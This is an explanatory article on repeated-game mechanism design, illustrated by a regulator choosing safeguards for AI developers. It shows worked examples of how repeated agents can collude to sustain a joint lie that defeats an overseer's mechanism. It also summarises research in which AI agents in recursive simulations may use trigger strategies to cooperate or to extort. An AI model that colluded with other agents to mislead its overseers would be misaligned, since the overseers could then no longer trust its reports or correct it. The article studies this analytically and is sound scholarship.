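# Repeated-game mechanism design for AI developers and AI systems

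## What does it mean to implement an outcome, and what does repetition add?

Repeated-game mechanism design is the study of how an overseer can steer people or organisations that know things it does not, when they face its rules repeatedly. It combines two parts of economic theory. Implementation theory, which grew out of Leonid Hurwicz's papers of 1960 and 1972, is the search for rules that achieve a given goal even though everyone under them pursues their own aims. The theory of repeated games concerns what people do differently when they expect to meet again. Kalai and Ledyard published an early paper combining the two in 1998, and Lee and Sabourian (2009), in *Efficient Repeated Implementation*, still counted only a few such papers.

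Suppose three AI developers are each about to release a new generation of model, and a regulator must impose one of four safeguards on all three: a test by the developer itself, an outside audit, a staged release, or a hold. The right choice depends on how risky the new generation is, which the developers know but the regulator does not. A developer that wants to avoid an audit has little reason to volunteer this information.

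The regulator is the *overseer* (economists also say planner or designer), the developers are the *agents*, and the safeguard the overseer imposes is the *outcome*. The *state*, written θ, is whatever the agents know and the overseer does not, here the level of risk. How much each agent likes an outcome also depends on the state, so agent i gets a payoff u_i(a, θ) from outcome a in state θ. The overseer's target is a *social choice function* f, which assigns one desired outcome f(θ) to each possible state, such as the self-test when risk is low and the audit when it is high. Since the overseer cannot see θ, it cannot simply order f(θ) and has to set up a *mechanism*, which consists of the messages each agent may send and a rule that assigns an outcome to each combination of messages.

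The obvious mechanism is for the overseer to ask each developer to report "low" or "high" risk and go with the majority. Suppose every developer prefers the self-test at any level of risk. Reporting "low" is then a *dominant strategy*, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the other agents do. If they all report "low", dangerous models get self-tests. Truthful reporting is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. If all three developers truthfully report a high risk, none of them can change the majority by lying. The mechanism therefore has a good equilibrium too, but every developer prefers the bad one, in which they all report "low".

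This is why implementation theorists usually want more than one good equilibrium. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom 2002) defines *full implementation* as requiring that, in every state, the set of equilibrium outcomes equals the set of wanted outcomes. For a social choice function f, this means that the mechanism has an equilibrium in every state θ and that every equilibrium in that state leads to f(θ).

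It may seem surprising that an overseer can ever manage this without knowing θ. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, gave a small example in which it can. An energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. In state 1 Alice ranks gas over oil over coal over nuclear, and Bob ranks nuclear over oil over coal over gas. In state 2 Alice ranks nuclear over gas over coal over oil, and Bob ranks oil over gas over coal over nuclear. The authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, because these are the fuels that both consumers place first or second. If it asks them for the state, Alice always claims state 2 and Bob always claims state 1, since she prefers gas to oil in both states and he prefers oil to gas. The authority does better to let Alice pick a row and Bob a column:

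| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice: top | oil | coal |
| Alice: bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob prefers the left column whichever row Alice picks, and given that column Alice prefers oil to nuclear, so they end at oil. In state 2, Alice prefers the bottom row whichever column Bob picks, and given that row Bob prefers gas to nuclear, so they end at gas. Each state has one Nash equilibrium, and it gives the fuel the authority wants. The authority never wants coal or nuclear, but includes them to make the wrong moves unattractive.

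### What an overseer can do in a single round

An overseer would like every agent to have a dominant strategy, because then nobody has to guess what the others will do. But Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that if f selects at least three different outcomes across the possible states, and the agents may have any strict rankings of the outcomes, then a mechanism can implement f in dominant strategies only if f is dictatorial. A dictatorial rule always gives one particular agent its favourite among the outcomes that the rule ever selects. More elaborate mechanisms do not help, because of the revelation principle. If any mechanism gives the agents dominant strategies that lead to f, then reporting truthfully is also a dominant strategy when the overseer just asks the agents for their rankings and applies f.

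Borda's voting rule shows the failure. Suppose developers rank four safeguards. Each developer's first choice gets 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the last 1, and the safeguard with the highest total wins.

- Developer 1 ranks self-test, audit, staged release, hold; developers 2 and 3 rank audit, self-test, staged release, hold. The audit wins by 11 points to 10.
- Developer 1 falsely puts the audit last. The audit drops to 9 points, the self-test keeps its 10, and developer 1 gets its favourite.

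Borda knew about this, and according to Maskin and Sjostrom he meant his rule only for "honest men".

The impossibility result depends on the assumption that agents could rank the outcomes in any order. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, points out that positive results appear once the designer can rule some preferences out. In the best-known case, agents value money in the same way and the overseer can charge them. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms then make truth-telling a dominant strategy, although the payments may not sum to zero. With only two outcomes, ordinary majority voting is enough to make truth-telling a dominant strategy.

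The other way out is to settle for Nash equilibrium, which requires that the agents know the state and that each correctly predict what the others will do. A much larger class of targets can then be implemented, and Eric Maskin found the property that marks its boundary. A social choice function f is *monotonic* if the following holds for every pair of states θ and θ′, where a = f(θ). If, for every agent, each outcome that is no better than a in θ is still no better than a in θ′, then f(θ′) = a. Informally, if the chosen outcome does not fall relative to any other outcome in any agent's ranking, it must still be chosen.

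Any f that a mechanism implements in Nash equilibrium must be monotonic, and the proof is short. Take the equilibrium messages that lead to a in state θ. Each agent could have reached certain other outcomes by changing its own message, and it liked none of them better than a. If a has fallen against nothing in θ′, each agent still likes none of them better. The same messages are therefore an equilibrium in θ′ as well, and they still lead to a. Maskin's example of a rule that fails the test is a variation on his energy story:

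- State 1: Alice ranks gas, oil, coal, nuclear; Bob ranks nuclear, oil, coal, gas; the authority wants oil.
- State 2: Alice ranks gas, oil, nuclear, coal; Bob ranks as before; the authority wants nuclear.

Neither player ranks oil lower relative to any other option in state 2 than in state 1. Any pair of moves that is an equilibrium with oil as its outcome in state 1 is therefore also an equilibrium in state 2, and no choice of game can prevent this.

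The regulator in the safeguard story has the same problem. Each of its three developers ranks the safeguards the same way at low and high risk, so a monotonic rule would have to impose the same safeguard at both. As long as the developers' preferences do not change with the risk, no questionnaire or voting scheme can avoid this in a single round. The regulator needs a developer whose preferences do change, such as one that fears liability for a dangerous model and so prefers the audit to the self-test when risk is high.

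Monotonicity is necessary but not quite sufficient. The extra condition is *no veto power*, which means that if all agents, or all but one, rank outcome a at the top in state θ, then f(θ) = a. With three or more agents, monotonicity and no veto power together guarantee that some mechanism implements f in Nash equilibrium. Maskin circulated this theorem in 1977 and published it in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999). The theorem requires at least three agents because the overseer must be able to tell who deviated, and if there are only two agents and they contradict each other, either could be lying.

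The proof consists of a mechanism that works for any such f. In the version Lee and Sabourian use, every agent announces a state, an outcome and a whole number, and the overseer applies three rules.

1. If all agents announce the same state θ, the outcome f(θ) and the number zero, the result is f(θ).
2. If exactly one agent dissents from such a consensus and asks for outcome b, it gets b only if, in the state the others announced, it would like b no better than f(θ). Otherwise the result stays f(θ).
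3. In every other case the agent with the highest number gets the outcome it named, and a tie goes to the agent listed first.

Suppose the true state is θ′ but everyone claims θ, and f would give a different outcome in θ′. Since f is monotonic, some agent has an outcome b that it likes no better than f(θ) in state θ but strictly prefers to f(θ) in θ′. That agent can ask for b and get it under rule 2, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium. If the agents' reports disagree, rules 2 and 3 let at least all agents but one win by naming a higher number. Those agents will keep their reports only if they already have their favourite outcome, and the no-veto-power condition then ensures that this outcome is the target. Maskin and Sjostrom say that such mechanisms are not meant to be realistic; they are used to show what is possible.

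The no-veto-power condition has no effect when the outcomes are divisions of goods, since two agents will never agree on who should have everything. It can matter when the outcomes are safeguards. Even if one of the three developers came to prefer the audit at high risk, the other two would still rank the self-test first, and the condition would then require the self-test. Benoît and Ok (2008), in *Nash implementation without no-veto power*, showed that an overseer with three or more agents can drop the condition if its mechanism may include lotteries or awards, none of which are used in equilibrium. One developer who prefers the audit at high risk would therefore be enough in principle, provided that the overseer has something to award.

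### The same agents, round after round

In the repeated version, the problem recurs in rounds t = 1, 2, 3, ..., one for each generation of models. The overseer chooses a *regime* instead of a single mechanism. A regime is a plan that fixes each round's mechanism as a function of the *history*, which is what happened in earlier rounds. In *Repeated Nash Implementation* (Mezzetti and Renou, 2015), the overseer's history contains past mechanisms and messages, and the agents' history also contains past states. The paper assumes *perfect monitoring* among the agents, meaning that each agent sees every past message and state. Lee and Sabourian add the assumption that the overseer can commit to the regime at the outset. This is a strong assumption because the overseer may find it inconvenient to do what it announced once an agent has misbehaved.

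Agents care about the future, but less than about the present. If an agent earns u_t in round t, its *discounted average payoff* is

(1−δ) Σ δ^(t−1) u_t, summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

where the *discount factor* δ lies between 0 and 1 and gives the weight of the next round relative to this one. The factor 1−δ in front makes the weights add up to one, so that an agent with 3 in every round has an average of 3, and payoffs from the long game are on the same scale as payoffs from a single round. With δ = 0.9 the present round carries a tenth of the total weight and the first ten rounds about 65 per cent. A patient agent is one with δ close to 1.

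Rounds can be "independent" in two senses. *Statistical independence* means that the state of one round carries no information about the state of the next. Lee and Sabourian assume this, with each round's state drawn afresh from the same distribution, whereas Kalai and Ledyard take the opposite extreme of a state that never changes. *Strategic independence* means that neither the rules nor the payoffs of a round depend on play in another. An overseer can keep the rules independent of earlier play by using what Lee and Sabourian call a history-independent regime, which fixes the sequence of mechanisms in advance. But the overseer cannot stop the agents from remembering, so an agent's behaviour in round 8 may depend on what another agent did in round 7 even when the rules of round 8 do not. The theory of repeated games is built on this dependence.

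The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Two developers each decide in every round whether to test their models thoroughly or to skimp. If both test, each gets 3. If both skimp, each gets 1. If only one skimps it gets 5, and its rival gets 0. In a single round skimping is dominant. Now let both play a *trigger strategy*: test as long as both have always tested, and skimp forever once anyone has skimped. Write R for the payoff when both test, T for the temptation of skimping alone and P for the payoff when both skimp. A developer that stays in line averages R. One that breaks away gets T in that round, and afterwards can do no better than P, because its rival now skimps for good. Staying in line is therefore at least as good when

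R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, which rearranges to δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With the numbers above, the threshold is (5−3)/(5−1) = 1/2. At δ = 0.6, a defector averages 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. At δ = 0.4, it averages 3.4, so it does better by defecting. The threat is also credible, because skimping is the best reply to a rival who skimps.

Friedman generalised this argument in 1971. He showed that if the agents are patient enough, equilibria of the infinitely repeated game can produce any feasible average payoffs that give every agent more than it gets in some Nash equilibrium of the single round. His equilibria are *subgame perfect*, which means that the strategies remain an equilibrium after every possible history, so they don't depend on threats that agents wouldn't carry out.

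The *folk theorem* is more general. An agent's reservation value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can. Every feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each agent more than its reservation value can arise in a Nash equilibrium, again for δ close enough to 1. The proof replaces Friedman's punishment with a harsher one, in which the others hold a defector to its reservation value forever. But this punishment may also hurt the punishers, who would then prefer to stop.

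Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, worked out when the result still holds if agents must be willing to carry out the punishments. With two agents it always holds. With n agents, where n is three or more, it holds if the set of payoffs that beat the reservation values has dimension n, which for three agents means the set is a solid rather than a flat sheet or a line. In their strategies, the agents punish a defector only long enough to wipe out its gain, then give everyone who helped a small permanent bonus. Dimension n makes that bonus possible because the agents can raise the punishers' payoffs without raising the payoff of the one they punished. Fudenberg and Maskin also show how the result can fail without this condition, using a game in which three players each choose one of two actions and all get 1 if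 their choices match and 0 if they don't. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, so the reservation value is 0. But the two punishers also get 0, and no bonus can go to them alone because all three players always get the same payoff. However patient the players are, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them an average below 1/4.

No real agent plays a game forever, but simulation can, in theory, give AI agents the same incentives in a single encounter. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider AI agents that, before they act, watch a simulation of their own encounter, in which the simulated agents watch a further simulation, and so on. Each attempt to simulate fails with some small probability, such as 1 per cent, which ends the chain. None of the agents can tell whether it is the real one, so each must act as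 though a later copy will see what it did. Kovarik et al. prove that this one-off encounter is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, with a 1 per cent failure rate corresponding to δ = 0.99, so the folk theorems also apply. They claim this only for agents that behave rationally, and they leave open whether real AI systems do. They also note that the trigger strategies that support cooperation can be used to extort a lopsided deal.

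### Leverage for the overseer, and for the agents

Repetition lets the overseer promise an agent better mechanisms later in exchange for honesty now, or threaten worse ones, which it cannot do in a single round. Mezzetti and Renou stress that a regime can also compensate an agent for breaking with a collusive scheme before the scheme does damage.

Repetition also lets the overseer use how strongly agents feel, which rankings alone do not capture. In an example from Lee and Sabourian, an object goes to one of three agents without payment. In one state, agent 1 values it at 30 and agent 2 at 10. In the other state, those values are swapped. Agent 3 always values it at 20. The overseer wants the object to go to whoever values it at 30. Every agent always prefers having the object to not having it, so the rankings are the same in both states. The target is therefore not monotonic, and no mechanism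 secures it in one round. Over many rounds, however, agents 1 and 2 have their own reason to like the target. If the states are equally likely, it gives each of them an average of 15 per round, while alternating between the two regardless of the state would give each of them 10.

The agents gain the same leverage. They too can reward and punish one another across rounds, and the folk theorem, which is good news for anyone who hopes for cooperation, is bad news for an overseer that needs *every* equilibrium to be the right one. Lee and Sabourian make the point with a target that satisfies monotonicity and no veto power, so that Maskin's three-rule mechanism secures it in a single round. There are three agents, and the entries are the payoffs of agents 1, 2 and 3 in that order:

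| Outcome | State θ′ | State θ″ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 4, 2, 2 (wanted) | 3, 1, 2 |
| b | 0, 3, 3 | 0, 4, 4 (wanted) |
| c | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 2, 3 |

If the overseer runs the three-rule mechanism in every round, all three agents can claim θ″ whatever the true state is, so that they always get b. In a single round, this lie would fail in state θ′, because agent 3 could dissent, ask for c and get 4 instead of 3. In the repeated game, the other agents can deter this by reporting honestly in every round after agent 3 dissents, which gives agent 3 only 2 whenever the state is θ′. Agent 3 thus weighs a gain of 1 now against a loss of 1 in every later round with state θ′. If the two states are equally likely, it keeps lying whenever δ is at least 2/3. Agent 2 has no reason to deviate, because it already gets its favourite outcome in both states. Agent 1 loses 4 in each round with state θ′, but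 it still goes along because the only request rule 2 would grant it is c, which is worth nothing to it.

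## If honesty is the dominant strategy in one round, does it stay dominant when rounds repeat?

Maskin's three-rule mechanism failed under repetition because an agent's best report there depends on what the others do, and repetition gives the others reasons to do something else. A mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy in one round removes that dependence within the round, but honesty can still stop being dominant when rounds repeat. Mezzetti and Renou give an example with two experts and two tasks.

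### Two experts and one worthwhile task

In each round an overseer can put two experts to work on task A or task B. Only one task is worth doing, and the experts know which one but the overseer does not. Working on the worthless task costs an expert nothing, while working on the worthwhile task costs it 1 if the other expert works on it too and 3 if it works alone. The overseer wants both experts on the worthwhile task at a wage of 1 each, which just covers their costs.

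The mechanism has each expert name a task. If they name the same task, both go to it for a wage of 1. If they name different tasks, each goes to the task that *the other* named, for a wage of 2. Suppose A is the worthwhile task, so that an honest expert names A and a liar names B. The payoffs are wages minus costs:

| | Expert 2 honest | Expert 2 lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 honest | both on A: 1 − 1 = 0 each | expert 1 on B: 2 − 0 = 2; expert 2 alone on A: 2 − 3 = −1 |
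| Expert 1 lies | expert 1 alone on A: 2 − 3 = −1; expert 2 on B: 2 − 0 = 2 | both on B: 1 − 0 = 1 each |

If B is the worthwhile task, the letters swap and the numbers stay the same.

An expert whose partner is honest gets 0 for honesty and −1 for lying. An expert whose partner lies gets 2 for honesty and 1 for lying. Honesty is therefore strictly dominant, beating lying by 1 in both cases. This works because an expert's report never affects which task that expert is sent to. If the partner is honest, the expert goes to the worthwhile task anyway, and lying only leaves it there alone, which raises its cost by 2 and its wage by 1. If the partner lies, the expert goes to the worthless task, and honesty creates a disagreement that raises its wage.

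In the table, each lie lowers the liar's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, whatever the partner reports. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which honesty is the selfish choice that leaves both experts worse off, as skimping is in the developers' game. Both experts would prefer to lie together and collect their wages for doing nothing useful, but in a single round they cannot hold each other to it.

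### Repeating the mechanism forever

Now let the overseer run the same mechanism in every round without end. The experts can use the same trigger strategy as the developers, except that here they cooperate by lying and punish by being honest. An expert that keeps lying averages 1, while one that turns honest gets 2 once and 0 from then on, an average of 2(1−δ). The joint lie is therefore an equilibrium if

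1 ≥ 2(1−δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 0.9, an expert that switches to honesty averages only 0.2. This is the harshest possible punishment, because an honest expert never gets less than 0 in any round. So when δ is below 1/2, no punishment can keep the experts lying in every round.

A threshold of 1/2 is easy to meet. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, derives the same figure for a prisoner's dilemma and translates it into a discount rate of 100 per cent per round. The discount factor can also represent the probability of another round, so experts who care about the future as much as the present could sustain the joint lie even if each round had only an even chance of being followed by another. The overseer can raise the threshold to 2/3 by making the rules depend on past reports, but patient experts exceed that too.

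Whether the experts can keep up their joint lie depends on how much they value the future at each point relative to the temptation to defect, and an endless horizon does not settle this by itself. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives 2 each, mutual defection gives 0, and a lone defector gets x while its victim gets −3. The players' discount factor can start arbitrarily close to 1 but declines towards 1/2 over the rounds. With x = 5, the players never cooperate in equilibrium, although the game has no last round. With x = 4, they can cooperate forever if the discount factor declines slowly enough. The formula from the developers' game, δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P), explains both results. For x = 5 it gives a threshold of 3/5, and the discount factor eventually falls below this, so cooperation unravels from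 the distant future back to the present. For x = 4 the threshold is 1/2, and the discount factor always stays above it. The two experts also have a threshold of 1/2, so they could keep up their joint lie under the same declining discount factor.

### A known last round

The overseer's position improves if everyone knows that round T is the last. In any Nash equilibrium, both experts must be honest in round T, because an expert that planned to lie there could switch to honesty, gain 1 and lose nothing afterwards. Both therefore earn 0 in round T. An expert that planned to lie in round T−1 could instead be honest in both rounds. It would gain 1 in round T−1 and lose nothing in round T, where an honest expert earns at least 0 whatever its partner does. So neither expert lies in round T−1, and the same argument applies to each earlier round in turn. Honesty in every round is the only Nash equilibrium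 outcome, and as Mezzetti and Renou point out, the overseer can secure its target for any finite number of rounds by running the same mechanism each time.

This argument relies on the single round having only one equilibrium, whose payoff of 0 is also the least to which a partner can hold an honest expert. If a one-round game has several equilibria with different payoffs, the agents can use the worse ones near the end to punish earlier deviations. Benoît and Krishna show that folk theorems then hold for long but finite games. They also say that observed behaviour in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas fits the predictions for the infinite game, which is bad for this overseer because cooperating here means lying. The argument also requires the last round to be known. Rasmusen points out that a game with a constant chance of ending behaves like an endless one, however short it is likely to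 be, while a game that must end by some fixed date behaves like a finite one.

Even with a known last round, honesty is no longer a *dominant* strategy. Suppose expert 2 plans to be honest in round 1 and then to lie in every later round if expert 1 lied in round 1, but to stay honest otherwise. With two rounds and δ = 0.9, expert 1 gets a total of 0 if it is always honest. If it lies in round 1 and is honest in round 2, it gets −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. Over T rounds, the lie pays whenever

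2(δ + δ² + … + δ^(T−1)) > 1.

Expert 2's plan is foolish, since it gives up 1 in each later round for nothing, but a dominant strategy has to do at least as well as any other even against foolish partners. Rasmusen makes the same point about the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where defecting in every round is the only Nash outcome of the finitely repeated game but is not a dominant strategy.

With no last round, the sum on the left becomes 2δ/(1−δ), which exceeds 1 when δ is above 1/3. No partner can offer a reward larger than 2 in every future round, so permanent honesty is dominant exactly when δ is at most 1/3. Between 1/3 and 1/2, honesty is no longer dominant, but the experts still cannot sustain a permanent joint lie. They can sustain one when δ is at least 1/2.

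### When one-round dominance does carry over

Three conditions are together enough for dominance to survive at any discount factor.

1. Payoffs add up across rounds. An agent's total is the discounted sum of what it gets in each round, and neither the state of a round nor the value of its outcome depends on earlier play.
2. The mechanism ignores history. The rules of each round are fixed in advance.
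3. No agent's later play can respond to another's earlier play.

The proof takes a few lines. Pick an agent i, and fix the others' strategies, the states that will occur and any coins the others will toss. By condition 3, the others will send the same messages in round t whatever agent i has sent before. By condition 2, the outcome of round t then depends only on those messages and on what agent i sends in round t. By condition 1, agent i's total is

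Σ δ^(t−1) u_i(g_t(m_(i,t), m_(−i,t)), θ_t),

where g_t is the outcome rule of round t, m_(i,t) is agent i's message and m_(−i,t) stands for the messages of all the others. Agent i's message in round t appears in one term of this sum and nowhere else, so the agent can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately. Since honesty is dominant in a single round, the honest message maximises each term whatever the others send. Honesty in every round is therefore at least as good as any other plan, and because this holds for every possible sequence of states and coin tosses, it also holds on average. For an infinite number of rounds the argument only requires that payoffs be bounded, so that the sum is finite.

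The agents' incentives depend on strategic independence, which requires conditions 1 to 3. The proof does not assume that the states are statistically independent, so this round's worthwhile task may predict the next round's very well.

The joint lie in the game with no last round meets conditions 1 and 2 but fails condition 3, because each expert's future reports depend on whether the partner has kept lying. The partner who rewards lies in a finite game also violates only condition 3. Keeping past reports secret would not help this overseer, because each expert goes to the task that the other named and so learns the other's report from its own assignment. The overseer would have to bring in new experts each round or change the mechanism.

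Condition 2 fails if the overseer itself bases later payments on today's report. Suppose it worries that the experts neglect task B, and pays anyone who names B an extra 2 in the next round. When A is the worthwhile task, an expert who names B loses 1 now and gains 2δ later, so an expert whose discount factor δ is above 1/2 will lie, even if its partner never reacts.

Condition 1 fails, for example, when three users each have one job for a central facility that can handle one job per round. The jobs are worth 10, 8 and 2 to them, and δ = 0.9. In every round, the overseer holds a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder gets the slot and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy in a single auction. But if all three users do this in the repeated auction, the first user pays 8 for its slot and keeps 2. If it bid 5 in round 1 instead, the second user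 would win that round, and the first user would then win round 2 against a bid of 2 and keep 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 7.2. The rounds are linked because a slot is worth nothing to a user whose job is already done.

The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the experts with δ at or below 1/3 show. Still, the conditions are hard to meet, because people who deal with each other repeatedly usually notice what the others did, and many decisions change what later decisions are worth.

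### Honest, provided that the others are honest

Economists who design mechanisms for many rounds therefore usually settle for a weaker standard than dominance. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) uses one called *periodic ex post incentive compatibility*. A mechanism meets it if reporting honestly is each agent's best response when the others report honestly, regardless of the history or the others' current states.

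Periodic ex post incentive compatibility is weaker than dominance because it requires honesty to be an agent's best choice only when the others are honest. It is stronger than requiring honesty to be best on average, because an agent would still want to be honest if it could see everything the others know at that moment. The word "periodic" means that the agent may still regret its report because of information that comes to light later. Suppose a bidder expects a licence to be worth 6, reports this, wins at a price of 5 and then learns that the licence is worth 2. It will wish it had reported less, but nothing anyone knew at the time would have changed its report.

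Bergemann and Välimäki achieve this with payments, for agents who value money in the same way. In each round the agents report their states, and the overseer takes the decision a* that maximises the discounted sum of everyone's payoffs. For each agent i it also works out a*₋ᵢ, the decision that would have been best for the others if i were absent. Agent i then pays

p_i = Σ [v_j(a*₋ᵢ) − v_j(a*)] + δ [W₋ᵢ(a*₋ᵢ) − W₋ᵢ(a*)],

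where the sum runs over all agents j other than i, v_j(a) is agent j's payoff this round from decision a, and W₋ᵢ(a) is the most the others could expect from the next round onwards, without i, if the overseer takes decision a now. The first part is what i's presence costs the others today, and the second is what today's decision costs them later. The second part can be negative.

It is negative in the case of the three users of the facility. If the first user takes round 1, the others lose the 8 that the second user would have got, but both of their jobs are still waiting. From round 2 on, these jobs are worth 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 9.8, instead of the 2 that would have been left if the second user had gone first. The first user therefore pays 8 − 0.9 × (9.8 − 2) = 0.98, which is what the other two lose by waiting one round, and keeps 9.02. If it understated its value to go second, it would pay 0.2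 in round 2 and its total would be worth 0.9 × 9.8 = 8.82. If it went last, it would pay nothing and get 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The second user has no reason to go first. It gets 0.9 × (8 − 0.2) = 7.02 by waiting its turn, but if it went first it would pay 1.18 and keep 6.82.

The general proof follows the same logic. Suppose agent i's report leads the overseer to some decision a, and everyone is honest afterwards. Add up i's payoff this round, its payment and its expected future. Most of the terms cancel, and what remains is

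(everyone's total discounted payoff if the overseer takes decision a) − (what the others would get if i had never been there).

Agent i's report doesn't affect the second part. The first part is what the overseer maximises when it knows the true states, so i cannot do better than reporting its own state truthfully. It's enough to check lies in a single round, because if a longer plan of lies benefited the agent, some single lie in it would too.

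In one round, this argument would not need the other agents to be honest, because the payment depends on their reports, which agent i cannot change. Over several rounds it does need their honesty, because the overseer computes W₋ᵢ from today's reports, assuming that the others' states will develop as those reports imply and that the others will report those states truthfully. If they instead later reward or punish agent i for what it says today, the cancellation no longer works.

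The theorem also assumes that each agent's payoff depends only on its own state, and that one agent's state carries no information about another's. Under these assumptions, the mechanism works even when decisions affect later rounds, as with the facility, and when agents learn as they go, such as a licence holder who only finds out what the licence is worth by using it. No agent does better by leaving, whatever has happened so far. The overseer has to commit only to the current round's payments, not to a long-term plan, because the efficient plan it chose at the start remains efficient later. If the agents' possible preferences are varied enough, this is the only efficient mechanism that meets the incentive and participation requirements at every history and also stops charging or paying agents once they no longer affect any decision. *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, an elementary introduction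 to the field, presents it as a special case of the dynamic counterpart of the Groves mechanisms. In a single round, the Groves mechanisms are the only efficient mechanisms in which honesty is dominant.

But periodic ex post incentive compatibility only establishes that honesty is an equilibrium. It doesn't rule out others. If expert 2 will be honest in every round no matter what, honesty is expert 1's best response after any history, so the repeated task mechanism satisfies the condition. The joint lie is also an equilibrium, and both experts prefer it, even though it doesn't satisfy a comparable condition.

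The dynamic pivot mechanism has the same problem, since its agents see each other's past reports. Suppose two bidders compete for a licence in every round, and each bidder's value is drawn afresh each time, uniformly between 9 and 10. Today's winner has no effect on tomorrow's values, so the δ term is zero and the winner pays the loser's reported value. Honest bidders earn only about 0.17 each per round on average, because their values are so close. If they instead take turns winning, with the other bidder reporting a value of 0, each wins every second round for free and averages about 4.75 per round. A bidder that breaks the arrangement gains at most 1 before the other returns to honest bidding for good. Reasonably patient bidders will therefore keep taking turns, and half the time the licence will go to the bidder who values it less.

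Another drawback of the pivot payments is that they are never negative, so money flows from the agents to the overseer. In *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2013), Athey and Segal designed payments that the agents make only to one another, so the payments sum to zero in every round. Bergemann and Välimäki describe this as extending to many rounds an idea that Arrow and, separately, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published in 1979, in which each agent pays for the *expected* effect of its report on the others rather than the actual effect.

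Even in a single round, honesty is not a dominant strategy under this mechanism. Suppose an object goes to whichever of two agents reports the higher value. Agent 1 values it at 6, and agent 2 values it at 2 or 10 with equal probability. If agent 1 is honest, it wins half the time. Winning deprives agent 2 of 2, so agent 1 pays agent 2 the expected loss of 1 whether or not it wins. Its average gain is 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2. If it reported more than 10, it would always win but pay 6, the average of 2 and 10, and gain nothing. It would also gain nothing by reporting less than 2. Honesty is therefore best on average, but if agent 1 found out that agent 2's value was 10, it would do better to report 0 and avoid the payment. Agent 2 pays agent 1 by the same method, so the payments sum to zero, and they don't change either agent's incentives because neither can influence what it receives.

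Over several rounds, an agent could influence what it receives, because its report today can change the decisions and expectations that determine the others' later payments. Athey and Segal solve this by rewarding or charging each agent in every round for the change its new report makes to the others' expected future payoffs. If the agent is honest, this change is zero on average before it reports, whatever anyone has said in earlier rounds, so the others cannot influence the expected payment. Honesty is then a Bayesian equilibrium, meaning that it is best on average over what the others might know, provided that they are honest and everyone has the probabilities right. An agent that learns more than it should about the others' states may have reason to lie. To keep agents from leaving, Athey and Segal also need them to be patient and their states to keep changing in a regular way, whereas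 Bergemann and Välimäki's agents stay at any discount factor.

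## Which outcomes can be implemented in dominant strategies over a long horizon?

The two experts could reward each other for lying because each of them reported again after seeing what the other had done. An overseer can prevent this by asking only once, but the agents' preferences must then stay the same from round to round so that their answers remain true. For this case, Kalai and Ledyard (1998) proved in *Repeated Implementation* that a patient overseer can implement every outcome function it cares about in dominant strategies, a result they call a "folk theorem" for implementation. In a single round, the overseer could implement only dictatorial rules this way.

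Lee and Sabourian's result holds when the agents' preferences are fixed and the overseer is more patient than the agents and cares only about the long run. The target may name different outcomes for different rounds, such as an audit in odd rounds and a staged release in even ones. The overseer is guaranteed the target only from some round onwards, which may be far away. In the ordinary folk theorem, more patient agents can sustain more outcomes, but here the agents' patience is an obstacle and the overseer's patience helps.

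### How one report can be enough

The following simple regime illustrates why such a result is possible, but it is not a reconstruction of Kalai and Ledyard's proof.

1. Before round 1, every agent privately reports its ranking of the outcomes. Nobody reports again.
2. In each of the first T rounds, the overseer draws one agent and one pair of outcomes at random, and enacts whichever of the two that agent's report ranks higher.
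3. From round T+1 onwards, the overseer applies its target rule to the original reports.

In the first phase, an agent's report matters only when the overseer draws that agent, and then it decides between two outcomes on its own. A false ranking puts at least one pair in the wrong order. Let p be the chance that the overseer draws this agent and this pair in a given round, and let ε be the smallest difference in payoff between any two outcomes. A lie then costs the agent at least pε per round on average, whatever the others have reported. In the second phase the lie may pay, but by no more than B per round, where B is the difference between the agent's best and worst outcomes. The first phase carries a share 1−δ^T of the agent's total concern and the second phase the remaining δ^T, so honesty is dominant if

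(1−δ^T) pε > δ^T B, which rearranges to δ^T < pε/(pε+B).

With three agents and three outcomes, there are three pairs, so p = 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If ε = 1 and B = 10, the right-hand side is 1/91, and at δ = 0.9 the first phase must last 43 rounds.

Suppose the target is Borda's rule, which developer 1 could manipulate in a single round. There are now three safeguards, and each developer gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second and 1 to its third. The self-test wins ties. Developer 1 values the self-test at 10, the audit at 1 and the staged release at 0. The other two developers rank the audit first, the self-test second and the staged release last. With honest reports, the audit wins by 8 points to 7. If developer 1 falsely ranks the audit last, the audit drops to 7 points and the self-test wins the tie, which is worth an extra 9 to developer 1 in every round of the second phase.

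In the first phase, the same lie lowers developer 1's payoff by 1 whenever the overseer asks it to choose between the audit and the staged release, which happens in one round out of nine. With T = 43 and δ = 0.9, the lie lowers its discounted average by about 0.110 in the first phase and raises it by about 0.097 in the second, so developer 1 does better by being honest. If the first phase lasted only 20 rounds, the loss would be 0.098 and the gain 1.09.

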